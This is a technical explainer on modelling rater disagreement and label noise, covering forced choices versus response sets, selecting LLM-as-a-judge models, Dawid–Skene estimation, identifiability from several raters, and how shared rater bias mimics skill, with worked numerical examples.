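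The number of possible complete rankings depends on why the doctor's ranking is incomplete. If the doctor listed the two most likely diagnoses, pneumonia is first, bronchitis is second, and asthma and heart failure can follow in either order, which leaves two complete rankings. If the doctor considers asthma and heart failure equally likely, no complete ranking without ties is correct, and a method that picks one would add a preference the doctor doesn't have.

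The ranking is also different from the diagnosis. If the patient has just one of the four conditions, only one diagnosis is correct, even though competent doctors may rank the conditions differently on the same evidence. If the patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, two diagnoses are correct. A researcher therefore needs to decide whether the model should predict a single disease, all the patient's diseases or a doctor's opinion of how likely each one is.

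### Partial-label training on several correct answers

Partial-label training can teach a classifier to reject correct labels when the sets are ontic, meaning that every label in a set is correct. In the earlier example of 100 similar medical answers, progressive reweighting raised the probability of "accurate" towards 1, which was a success because "partly" was a distractor.

Now suppose 100 very similar jokes, 40 marked {toxic} and 60 marked {toxic, not toxic}, with every tick correct. By the same calculation as before, the classifier gives "not toxic" a probability of 0.30 in the first fit, 0.18 in the second and 0.11 in the third. The probability keeps falling towards zero, even though "not toxic" was a correct label for 60 of the 100 jokes. The loss on summed probabilities leads to the same result, because it is lowest when "toxic" has a probability of 1.

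The problem doesn't depend on some jokes having only one tick. Hüllermeier and Cheng analyse a classifier with two possible labels and a single score s, where a positive score favours one label and a negative score favours the other. With the hinge loss, the minimum loss for an item with both labels in its set is

loss = max(0, 1 − |s|)

This is 1 when the score is zero, so that the classifier favours neither label, and 0 when the score is +1 or −1. Training therefore rewards a strong preference for either label. That is useful if exactly one label is right, because other items can indicate which one. If both are right, training still pushes the classifier to choose between them.

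Averaging the losses avoids this extreme. On the 100 jokes, it gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7 and "not toxic" a probability of 0.3. But the raters accepted "toxic" every time and "not toxic" 60% of the time, and a classifier whose probabilities must add up to 1 cannot represent both figures.

How much this matters depends on how people use the classifier. If a program only has to send one of two good replies, it can safely ignore the other. But if the same classifier grades replies, it will mark a good reply as a failure. It may also give a misleading count of outputs with some property.

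### How a response set becomes a single choice

Forced choices can hide the fact that a rater accepts more than one label. Guerdan and colleagues model how this happens in three steps:

1. The rater has a stable response set, which contains the options they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully.
2. Rater error may change this into a different observed response set, because the rater overlooks a reasonable option or accepts an unreasonable one.
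3. A forced-choice form makes the rater pick one option from the observed set.

For one item, let θ* list the share of raters with each stable response set. The error matrix E gives the probability that each stable set becomes each observed set, and the forced-choice matrix F gives the probability that a rater with each observed set picks each option. The shares of votes, O, are then

O = F × E × θ*

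Suppose 60% of raters answer yes and 40% answer no when asked if a comment is toxic. Assume for now that there are no errors and that raters who find both answers reasonable choose each half the time. The votes could have come from any of these populations:

| Only yes is reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Accept yes | Accept no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
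| 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

In the second row, 40% of raters accept only "yes" and another 40% accept both answers. Half of those who accept both choose "yes", so "yes" gets 60% of the votes. It gets the same share in the first row, where nobody accepts both. But "yes" is acceptable to 60% of raters in the first row and 80% in the second.

The forced-choice matrix shows the reason.

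| | Holds {yes} | Holds {no} | Holds {yes, no} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column is the average of the other two. Ten raters who accept both answers therefore produce the same expected votes as five who accept only yes and five who accept only no. Changing the tie-breaking rate from 0.5 doesn't help, because the last column is still a weighted average of the other two.

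A third option, "both are reasonable", solves the problem if raters always choose it when they accept both answers. Each response set then has its own option, so the share of votes for an option equals the share of raters with that response set. This is why Guerdan and colleagues' theorem requires an option for every possible response set.

Listing every possible response set as a separate option soon becomes impractical, since two labels have three sets, the three medical grades have seven, and a five-point scale has 31. Tick boxes can record any of these sets, but estimating how often raters choose each one still takes many ratings. Guerdan and colleagues had only eight ratings per summary on a five-point scale, so they reduced the scale to a yes-or-no judgement, counting a score of 4 or 5 as yes.

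Response sets could also slow raters down on tasks with many options, according to the documentation for the code behind *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, though they could make a simple yes-or-no task easier because the rater no longer has to agonise over the choice. The documentation calls for more research on this trade-off.

If a developer only needs to know how many raters accept one option, a clear instruction is enough. Suppose raters must choose yes whenever they think "toxic" is a reasonable label. If they follow the instruction, the share of yes votes equals the share of raters who accept "toxic". The developer still can't tell from the votes how many of those raters would also accept "not toxic".

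### Choosing an automated judge

Forced choices can make the wrong automated judge look best. Suppose a developer repeatedly asks two language models whether a comment is toxic and compares their answers with those of the human raters in the second row of the table of possible populations.

| | Only yes | Only no | Both | Forced choices of yes | Accept yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
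| Judge A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Judge B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Judge A has the same response sets as the human raters, but when it considers both answers reasonable and must choose one, it always chooses no. Judge B never accepts both answers, yet its forced choices match the human raters' perfectly, so a developer who looks only at forced choices would select judge B. Suppose a website blocks comments when at least 70% of raters would accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer. It would block this comment if it used the response sets of the human raters or judge A, but allow it if it used judge B's.

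Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the human and model shares that accept each option. For each item, they add up the squared differences between these shares, then average the totals over all items. Judge A's error is zero here, while judge B's is (0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.08.

They tested this approach on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. Each model rated items in both formats, with ten responses per item to estimate how often it gave each answer. They then measured how well the selected judges decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs have a given property.

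The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that judges selected with forced choices performed up to 31% worse, though the typical gap was smaller. In an example from the code's documentation, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth under the standard forced-choice method.

The human response sets in these experiments were reconstructions, because the original datasets contained only forced choices from people. Guerdan and colleagues used a sensitivity parameter, β, for the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If v is the share of votes for the positive option, the share of raters who accept it is

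v + β × (1 − v)

For example, if 40% of raters call a comment toxic and β is 0.3, the share who accept "toxic" is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. A filter with a 50% threshold would then block the comment, although most raters voted "not toxic". The researchers tried values of β in the range they had estimated for the language models. The experiments therefore show how much forced choices could mislead a developer if people hedge as the models do, but they don't show how often people hedge.

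The models differed widely in how they handled the two formats. In the August 2025 version of the paper, which compares eight models, estimates of β for judging whether a summary is fluent ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. These differences can affect the choice of judge even if people never accept two answers. In one example with β set to zero for people, a forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo for the fluency task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than that of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

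Keeping the full distribution of votes helped when hedging was rare. In the same version, selecting judges by one measure of the difference between the human and model distributions worked almost as well as using response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on the most common answer did worse even when β was small. It is less clear which distributional measure to use, since the August paper recommends a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the code's documentation recommends the related Jensen–Shannon divergence.

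### Raters who resolve ties differently

Developers with a large set of forced choices don't have to collect every rating again. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then using it to estimate how often a rater who chose one option would also have accepted others. In their experiments, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as full response sets.

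For this method, Guerdan and colleagues assume that, for a given item and response set, every rater has the same probability of making each error and of picking each option. For the small-sample method, they also assume that forced choices convert to response sets in the same way for every item.

Different tie-breaking habits can make the conversion badly wrong. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both, so 70% accept "toxic". Suppose also that a cautious group of raters chooses "toxic" in 90% of ties, while a lenient group does so in only 10%.

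| | Vote "toxic" | Vote "not toxic" | Share of "not toxic" voters who also accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious raters | 66% | 34% | 12% |
| Lenient raters | 34% | 66% | 55% |

If the paired sample comes from the cautious raters and the remaining votes come from the lenient ones, the estimated share who accept "toxic" is 0.34 + 0.12 × 0.66, or about 42%, while the true share is 70%. A sample with the same mix of raters as the full dataset would reduce this error on average, but when an item has only three raters, all three may be lenient.

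The assumption about errors also means that an expert and a careless beginner with the same stable response set must have the same chance of overlooking an option, so the model cannot give the expert's rating more weight. Researchers using the model also cannot tell from the ratings whether a missing tick was an oversight. Suppose the stable response sets are 40% {yes}, 20% {no} and 40% {yes, no}, but one in four of the raters who accept both answers overlooks "no". The observed sets are then 50% {yes}, 20% {no} and 30% {yes, no}. Raters who made no mistakes and whose stable response sets had these proportions would produce the same data.

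Errors in response sets don't always change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues derive a condition under which two judges keep their ranking. Roughly, the errors must not move the human ratings towards those of the worse judge. In their simulations, the errors were unrelated to the differences between judges, and the ranking changed little.

The condition can fail if people and a judge make the same mistake. Suppose 80% of careful raters would accept "toxic" for a sarcastic comment, but many actual raters miss the sarcasm, so only 60% tick it. A judge that also misses the sarcasm and estimates 60% will match the ratings exactly and score better than a judge that correctly estimates 80%. Adding raters who miss the sarcasm just as often would make the 60% figure more precise without correcting it.

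## Disagreement as structured label noise

If an item has one correct label, a rater who chooses a different one has made a mistake, for example by missing the sarcasm in a comment. Such mistakes often follow a pattern. One doctor may call nearly every chatbot answer accurate, while another marks answers down for small omissions. Most noise models of these patterns are designed for a single label from each rater, but researchers have extended some to candidate sets.

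### Four kinds of noise

Noise models differ in what they allow the probability of an error to depend on.

| Kind of noise | The probability of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Raters sometimes click the wrong button |
| Class-dependent | The true label | Raters often call partly accurate answers accurate, but seldom make that mistake with inaccurate ones |
| Item-dependent | The item | Raters overlook more errors in long answers than in short ones |
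| Rater-dependent | The rater | One doctor is more lenient than another |

Under random noise with q labels and an error rate of e, each wrong label has probability e/(q − 1). With three labels and a 20% error rate, raters would call 10% of accurate answers "partly" and 10% "inaccurate". This even split is unlikely on an ordered scale, where raters mostly confuse neighbouring grades.

Label errors can depend on both the rater and the true label. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes three models of raters. The simplest gives each rater one accuracy for all labels. A more detailed one gives each rater a separate accuracy for each true label but treats all wrong labels as equally likely. The most general gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table showing, for each true label, the probability that the rater gives each possible label.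 With three possible labels, these models need one, three and six numbers per rater, respectively.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard noise model uses the full confusion matrix. Dawid and Skene introduced it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, as Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) recount in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*. It makes three assumptions:

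- Each item has a hidden true label, which is k with probability d_k.
- Rater m has a confusion matrix A_m, in which A_m(k, l) is the probability that the rater answers l when the true label is k.
- Given the true label, the raters' answers are independent of one another.

The probability that M raters give the labels l_1, …, l_M is then

P(l_1, …, l_M) = sum over k of d_k × A_1(k, l_1) × … × A_M(k, l_M)

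A lenient doctor might have this confusion matrix:

| True grade | Says "accurate" | Says "partly" | Says "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Partly | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Inaccurate | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Suppose the three grades are equally common. When this doctor says "accurate", the answer is accurate with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.40 + 0.05) = 0.67. When the doctor says "inaccurate", the answer is inaccurate with probability 0.70/(0.10 + 0.70) = 0.88. Criticism from a lenient rater is therefore stronger evidence than praise, but a simple vote count gives them equal weight.

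With several raters, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes the result as a weighted vote. If there are two equally common labels and a rater has accuracy a on both, that rater's vote has weight log(a/(1 − a)). Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If the best rater disagrees with the other two, the other two win the vote, but the best rater's label still has a 49% chance of being correct.

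Independence given the true label means that one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Raters still agree often because they are judging the same item. Correlated mistakes can seriously distort the estimates.

The model also leaves out item-dependent noise. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a worker's chance of giving the correct label in this model as "class-dependent but data point-independent". The lenient doctor would then be as likely to overlook a mistake in a two-page answer as in a two-line one. *Learning from Multiple Annotators by Incorporating Instance Features* (2021) argues that using only confusion matrices limits how well a method can infer the true labels. One extension gives each item a difficulty value. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) goes further and gives each pair of rater and item its own probability of a correct answer. More flexible models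 can fit the data better, but it is harder to establish whether their parameters are identifiable.

### Estimation by expectation-maximisation

If we knew the true labels, we could fill in each confusion matrix by counting. If we knew the matrices, we could calculate how probable each label is for each item. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two calculations:

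1. Give each item starting probabilities, such as its vote shares. Two votes for "accurate" and one for "partly" become 2/3 and 1/3.
2. Estimate d_k as the average probability of label k over all items.
3. Estimate A_m(k, l) as the total probability of k on the items that rater m labelled l, divided by the total probability of k on all the items that rater m labelled.
4. Recalculate each item's probabilities. For label k, multiply d_k by A_m(k, l_m) for every rater who judged the item, then divide by the sum of these products over all labels.
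5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the probabilities of "partly" add up to 50 across all the items a doctor rated, and 20 of that comes from items the doctor called "accurate". Step 3 then estimates that the doctor calls partly accurate answers "accurate" 40% of the time.

The procedure can stop at a local maximum, where small changes to the parameters don't improve the fit but a very different set would, so researchers often run it from several starting points. Sparse data can also distort the estimates. If a rater has judged only two inaccurate answers and got both right, step 3 may estimate an error rate of zero, and that rater could then overrule everyone else. *Deep learning from crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2017) recommends adding a Dirichlet prior to each row of the matrix, which works like a few imaginary ratings that keep the estimates away from zero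 and one.

### Why three raters can identify what one cannot

It may seem circular to estimate accuracy without any known answers, but the rates at which raters agree contain the necessary information. The simplest case has two equally common labels, coded +1 and −1, and raters who are equally accurate on both. A rater with accuracy a has skill

s = 2a − 1

A skill of 1 means that the rater is always right, and a skill of 0 means that the rater is guessing.

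One rater's answers reveal nothing about skill, because half of them will be +1 whether the rater is an expert or tosses a coin.

Suppose we multiply two raters' answers for each item and average the products. Each answer is the true label multiplied by +1 if the rater is right and by −1 if the rater is wrong. The true label appears twice in the product and cancels out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Since the raters' mistakes are independent, the average is the product of their skills, s₁ × s₂. An average of 0.48 doesn't determine the individual skills, which could be 0.8 and 0.6 or 1 and 0.48.

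A third rater adds two more averages, which makes three equations for three unknown skills. Suppose the raters' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so their skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A researcher who doesn't know these numbers would observe the following:

| Pair of raters | How often they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

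Multiplying the two averages that involve rater 1 gives s₁² × s₂ × s₃, and dividing by the remaining average leaves s₁². Therefore

s₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

Rater 1's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The other skills are 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4.

Skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 would produce the same averages, so the researcher must also assume that the raters are better than chance overall. The calculation fails if rater 3 is guessing, because the formula for rater 1's skill then contains 0.48 × 0 / 0, which is undefined.

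A weak rater makes the estimate imprecise even when the calculation works. If the raters share 400 items, the average of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.05. An error of that size in that average alone would move rater 1's estimated accuracy to 0.86 or 0.95.

A similar argument applies when one label is more common than the other and each rater's accuracy depends on the label. Each rater then has two unknown accuracies, and the frequency of the labels is also unknown. With two raters, there are five unknowns, but the four possible combinations of answers give only three independent frequencies. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

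### Conditions for more than two labels

Ratings from three raters can also identify full confusion matrices for any number of labels if every label occurs and no row in any rater's matrix is a weighted combination of that matrix's other rows. The second condition fails if, for example, a rater treats partly accurate answers exactly like accurate ones. The result comes from tensor methods, which analyse how often each combination of three ratings occurs.

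Even then, the data identify the matrices only up to a relabelling. If a researcher swapped the hidden labels "accurate" and "inaccurate" and rearranged the matrices to match, the model would predict exactly the same ratings. Three labels allow six such arrangements, and five allow 120. To choose the right one, researchers typically assume that most raters are better than random, as *Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints* (2020) does. A more precise version of this assumption is diagonal dominance, which means that a rater is more likely to give a label when it is correct than when any other label is.

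Combinations of three ratings are hard to count reliably when raters share few items, so Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues use pairs. Their method relies on class specialists, raters who almost never give a certain label unless it is correct. If one doctor says "inaccurate" only when an answer is inaccurate, the other raters' ratings of those answers show how they rate inaccurate answers in general. This gives one row of each rater's matrix, and specialists for the other grades provide the remaining rows. No one needs to know who the specialists are, but they must share items with the other raters.

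The main version of this method needs two separate groups of raters, each with specialists for every label. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) shows that one group is enough if the researcher can estimate how two raters who never labeled the same item would have answered together. Two designated raters can make this possible by labeling some of the items that each of the others has judged.

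These methods cannot work on preference collections such as HH-RLHF, where each prompt has only one rater. Each rating can only be compared with ratings of similar items.

### Training a classifier at the same time

Deep-learning versions make that comparison by training a classifier and estimating the confusion matrices together. The classifier takes an item x and predicts its true label, with probability f_k(x) for label k. The confusion matrix then converts this into a prediction of what rater m will say:

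P(rater m says l | x) = sum over k of f_k(x) × A_m(k, l)

Suppose the classifier assigns an answer a probability of 0.6 for "accurate", 0.3 for "partly" and 0.1 for "inaccurate". The predicted probability that the lenient doctor says "partly" is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.235. If the doctor does say "partly", the loss is −log 0.235 = 1.45. Training adjusts both the classifier and the doctor's matrix to reduce this loss. After training, the developer can discard the matrices and use the classifier alone.

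But many combinations of classifier and matrix predict the same ratings. With just the lenient doctor's ratings, the classifier could learn to imitate the doctor, and the estimated matrix would then show no errors. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) penalises the trace of each matrix, which is the sum of the probabilities of a correct answer for each true grade. The trace is 3 for an error-free rater with three grades, but 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.70 = 2.1 for the lenient doctor. The penalty favours the explanation with the most rater error that still fits the data. Tanno and colleagues prove that this recovers the true matrices if the model fits the rating probabilities exactly and the true and estimated matrices are both diagonally dominant when averaged over raters. In their experiments, the method could recover the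 matrices even with one label per image.

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that the loss can recover the classifier and the matrices without a penalty, with small errors and up to a permutation of the labels. This requires enough ratings and, for each label, a near-specialist among the raters and at least one item on which that label is almost certainly correct.

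The proof does not require raters to be independent, because the loss compares each rating with the prediction for that rating and never uses the agreement between raters. For example, the result can still hold if one rater sometimes copies another. However, the proof assumes that, given the true label, a rater's errors do not depend on the item. Raters who all overlook the same kind of mistake in long answers would violate this assumption.

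GeoCrowdNet(F) adds a penalty that favours varied predictions across items and can work without specialists. It was tested on an image dataset labelled by 59 crowd workers and a music dataset labelled by 44.

| Method | Accuracy on images (LabelMe) | Accuracy on music |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then a classifier | 79.6% | 63.4% |
| Dawid–Skene, then a classifier | 78.3% | 64.7% |
| Joint training without a penalty (Crowdlayer) | 81.4% | 65.5% |
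| Joint training with the trace penalty | 80.9% | 66.4% |
| GeoCrowdNet(F) | 85.9% | 67.1% |
| MBEM, a form of expectation-maximisation | 80.1% | 69.0% |

On the images, the original Dawid–Skene procedure was slightly worse than a majority vote, so a more realistic model of the raters does not guarantee better labels. Comparisons between the joint methods also call for some caution because, as Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) point out in *crowd-hpo*, researchers usually run them either with default settings or with settings tuned on true labels, which are often unavailable in practice. The two kinds of settings can produce different rankings of the methods. Other recent work, such as *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023), lets the error probabilities depend on both the rater and the item.

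### Candidate sets as outcomes of noise

Noise models can treat a candidate set as just another possible answer. The true label is still one of q labels, but the rater's answer is now one of the 2^q − 1 non-empty sets. The matrix therefore has q rows and 2^q − 1 columns. For the grades accurate (A), partly (P) and inaccurate (I), it might look like this:

| Truth | {A} | {P} | {I} | {A, P} | {A, I} | {P, I} | {A, P, I} |
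|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | – | – | 0.25 | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| P | – | 0.40 | – | 0.40 | – | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| I | – | – | 0.60 | – | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Under coverage, the entries with a dash are zero because those sets omit the true label. Coarsening at random would also make the numbers within each column equal. They differ in the {A, P} column, so this set is evidence for "partly" over "accurate" by 0.40 to 0.25. An ordinary confusion matrix has only the three single-label columns and allows errors where the dashes are.

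This flexibility requires more parameters than a confusion matrix for single labels, which has 20 free parameters when there are five labels. Five labels form 31 non-empty sets, and the probabilities in each row must add up to 1, so each row has 30 free parameters and the five rows have 150. Under coverage, only the 16 sets that contain the true label can have non-zero probability, which leaves 15 free parameters per row and 75 in total.

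### Recovery when the matrix is known

Errandonea and colleagues' condition implies that a known matrix with linearly independent rows is enough for recovery. Training can then use a corrected loss. *Proper losses for learning from partial labels* (Cid-Sueiro, 2012) shows how to convert an ordinary loss into one that works on candidate sets and is still lowest, on average, when the classifier predicts the true probabilities.

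In the earlier example of advice about tablets, raters hedged on 20% of accurate cases and 40% of inaccurate ones, and {A}, {B} and {A, B} had frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. One correction ignores the hedged cases and multiplies the loss for {A} by 1/0.8 and the loss for {B} by 1/0.6. Each label then has a total weight of 0.5, which matches the true probabilities. This correction uses only the probability of a single tick for each true label, so with five labels it would need five numbers instead of 75. Cid-Sueiro likewise finds that the whole matrix isn't always needed.

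Knowing the matrix is not enough to establish the truth about each case. If a case is marked {A, B}, that label still has a one-in-three chance of being accurate, and only more information about the case can change this.

### Recovery when the matrix is unknown

With several independent raters, the matrix can be identifiable. The theorem about three raters also applies when raters answer with sets, because it depends on the number of true labels, not the number of possible answers.

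Under coverage, two raters can be enough. A rater who ticks only "inaccurate" must be right, so single ticks can serve as class specialists. Suppose a second rater judges the same cases in the tablet example. The original rater hedges on 20% of the cases that the second rater marks {A}, which are all accurate, and on 40% of those marked {B}. A single rater's sets could not identify these hedging rates, and P(A) = 0.5 follows from them. This calculation assumes that the raters hedge independently given the true label. If difficult cases make both of them hedge, the cases with single ticks are unusually easy, and the estimated hedging rates will be too low.

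Identifiability helps little without enough data. If a rater has judged 200 items spread evenly over five labels, each row has 30 free numbers to estimate from 40 items, so in practice researchers need a simpler model.

Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, in *Crowd Learning with Candidate Labeling*, use two numbers for each true label. A rater includes the true label with probability α and each wrong label with probability β, and decides on each label separately. With five labels, that makes 10 numbers per rater. Coverage is not an assumption, because α can be less than 1. They estimate the numbers with the Dawid–Skene procedure, replacing the counts in step 3 by

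- α = the share of items with true label k on which the rater ticked k
- β = the number of wrong labels ticked on those items, divided by (q − 1) times the number of items

As before, each item counts in proportion to its current probability of having label k. The published formula for β divides by q rather than by q − 1, the number of wrong labels, so with five labels it makes β a fifth too small.

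In simulations with four to ten raters, this method was usually more accurate than counting ticks. When expertise varied widely, it did as well as a method given the true α and β. But in one test with 100 items, accuracy fell as the procedure continued, probably because it was fitting 20 numbers per rater to too little data.

Letting raters choose several labels may also reduce the number of raters needed. *Candidate labeling for crowd learning* (Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, 2018) simulated raters who either gave one label or ticked several, with each rater's vote split evenly among the ticked labels. In one case with 32 labels, it took at least ten raters giving one label each to match the accuracy of five who could tick several. *Machine learning from crowds using candidate set-based labelling* (Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, 2022) adds a method that jointly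 estimates the labels and trains the classifier.

*Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (Yu, Ding and Bach, 2021) uses an even smaller model for automatic rules. One rule might detect stripes and answer {tiger, zebra}, while another detects claws and answers {tiger, lion}. Each rule has one accuracy for each true label and one rate of giving any answer, so with five labels it has six parameters. The model assumes that when a rule is right, all of its possible answers that contain the true label are equally likely, and that when it is wrong, all of its other answers are equally likely.

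They prove that this model is identifiable, apart from relabelling and rare exceptions, if the rules can be split into three groups, two of which can each single out every label. A group can do this by combining its rules' answers, as the stripe and claw detectors do for "tiger". On three text tasks, adding rules that give sets of labels raised accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points over using only single-label rules. The model suits people less well, because a doctor is much more likely to hesitate between "accurate" and "partly" than between "accurate" and "inaccurate".

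### Models fitted to people's sets

*Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) fits a very simple noise model to sets of answers from several people. It uses three existing datasets in which people ticked every answer they thought might be correct. The questions were about animals, textures and languages, and each had six or eight options and one true answer.

Their main model gives each person a single reliability p for each question. The person ticks the true answer with probability p and leaves out each wrong answer with the same probability. With m options, the expected number of ticks is

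(m − 1) − (m − 2) × p

More reliable people therefore tick fewer options on average, so a researcher can estimate p from how many options a person ticks, without knowing the answer. With six options, two ticks give p = 0.75 and three give p = 0.5. Each tick then counts as a vote with weight log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for a person who ticks two options and zero for a person who ticks three.

The data supported the idea that smaller sets are more reliable. A label picked at random from a person's set was more likely to be correct when the set was small, and the difference was larger than it would be if the sets were equally reliable. Giving more weight to votes from smaller sets clearly improved on counting ticks for the animals and languages, but not for the textures.

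The same formula fails with three medical grades. A person who ticks two of them gets p = 0, which gives the votes for both ticked grades a large negative weight. A doctor who ticks {accurate, partly} would in effect vote for "inaccurate". A model for this scale needs separate probabilities for including the true grade and for including a wrong one, as in the model by Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues.

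More detailed models of ratings of AI outputs exist, but they have a different target. Guerdan and colleagues assume a hidden response set instead of a hidden true label, so with five options their error matrix has 31 rows and 930 free parameters. They use the matrix to study the effects of error rather than to measure each rater's mistakes. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022) also allows the truth to be a set, and alternates between estimating that set and each voter's reliability.

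PLCIFAR10 has ten sets per photograph, so it would suit a test of a richer model of people's errors when there is one true label. Medical ratings would be a harder test. Allouche and colleagues warn that their method can fail when many non-experts are confidently wrong and the experts are unsure. If most raters tick only "accurate" because they don't know about a drug interaction, and the one pharmacist ticks {partly, inaccurate}, a rule that gives more weight to smaller sets gives the pharmacist the least.

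## Rater bias and the limits of recovering a common truth

Several raters have a shared bias when they tend to make the same error, such as missing the same drug interaction. Their mistakes are then not independent given the truth. Noise models can correct some kinds of bias, but a shared bias can look like skill because the raters agree with one another. The kind of bias determines whether the truth can be identified from ratings alone.

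| Bias | Example | What ratings alone can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and independent | One doctor often calls partly accurate answers accurate, whatever the others say | The truth, with three or more suitable raters |
| Strictness | One doctor marks every answer lower than the others do | Which raters are stricter, but not how strict they should be |
| Item-dependent | One doctor overlooks mistakes in long answers | The truth only if such items are rare and several raters judge them |
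| Shared | Several doctors overlook the same mistakes | Not the truth if all raters share the bias, and only sometimes if a few do |

### Two raters who make the same mistakes

In the earlier example with two equally common labels, three independent raters' answers had average pairwise products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which correctly gave accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

If raters 1 and 2 make independent mistakes, they are both wrong on 2% of items. Suppose instead that they learned the same outdated advice and are both wrong on 7%. Each is still as accurate as before, but they now agree on 84% of items instead of 74%, which raises their average product from 0.48 to 0.68. The formula for rater 1's skill then gives

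s₁ = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.95

The other skills follow by division, as before.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 70% | 67% |

The formula treats the extra agreement as skill, so it raises the estimated accuracy of both biased raters. It lowers rater 3's estimate because a rater who is 70% accurate should agree with one who is 98% accurate more often than rater 3 agrees with rater 1.

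The wrong estimates exactly reproduce all three average products and, if mistakes are equally common on both labels, the frequency of every combination of answers. More ratings would only make the wrong estimates more precise. The formula gives an impossible accuracy, above 100%, only if the average product for raters 1 and 2 exceeds 0.75.

The estimates also make the labels look too reliable. When raters 1 and 2 agree and rater 3 disagrees, the model gives the majority label a 99% chance of being correct, but the real chance is 82.5%.

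### Finding the biased pair

Adding a fourth rater can reveal that some raters share mistakes. Suppose rater 4 is right 75% of the time and makes independent mistakes. If all four raters made independent mistakes, the average product for raters 1 and 2 times that for raters 3 and 4 would equal the average product for raters 1 and 3 times that for raters 2 and 4. Here the first is 0.68 × 0.20 = 0.136 and the second is 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096, so at least two raters share mistakes.

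But the data don't show which two. Both of these explanations predict exactly the same frequency for every combination of answers:

| Explanation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 share mistakes (true) | 90% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Raters 3 and 4 share mistakes (false) | 98% | 86% | 67% | 71% |

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, the first two of which shared mistakes on ill patients. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings and fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. A standard plot of the model's unexplained correlations identified the right pair in only 12.1% of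 datasets and wrongly indicated the other two tests in 64.9%. The model also tended to overestimate the share of ill patients that the first two tests detect, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points.

Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that adding a term for shared mistakes to the model can leave the data with too little information for a unique estimate. With three raters and two labels, even a model that assumes raters err independently given the true label has as many unknowns as the data can determine.

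Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, are more optimistic. They recommend allowing for shared mistakes even when researchers are unsure that there are any, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. However, they had five tests, knew that one was independent of the other four, and built this into their models. A developer would need similar knowledge about raters, for example that one doctor trained in a different country from the rest.

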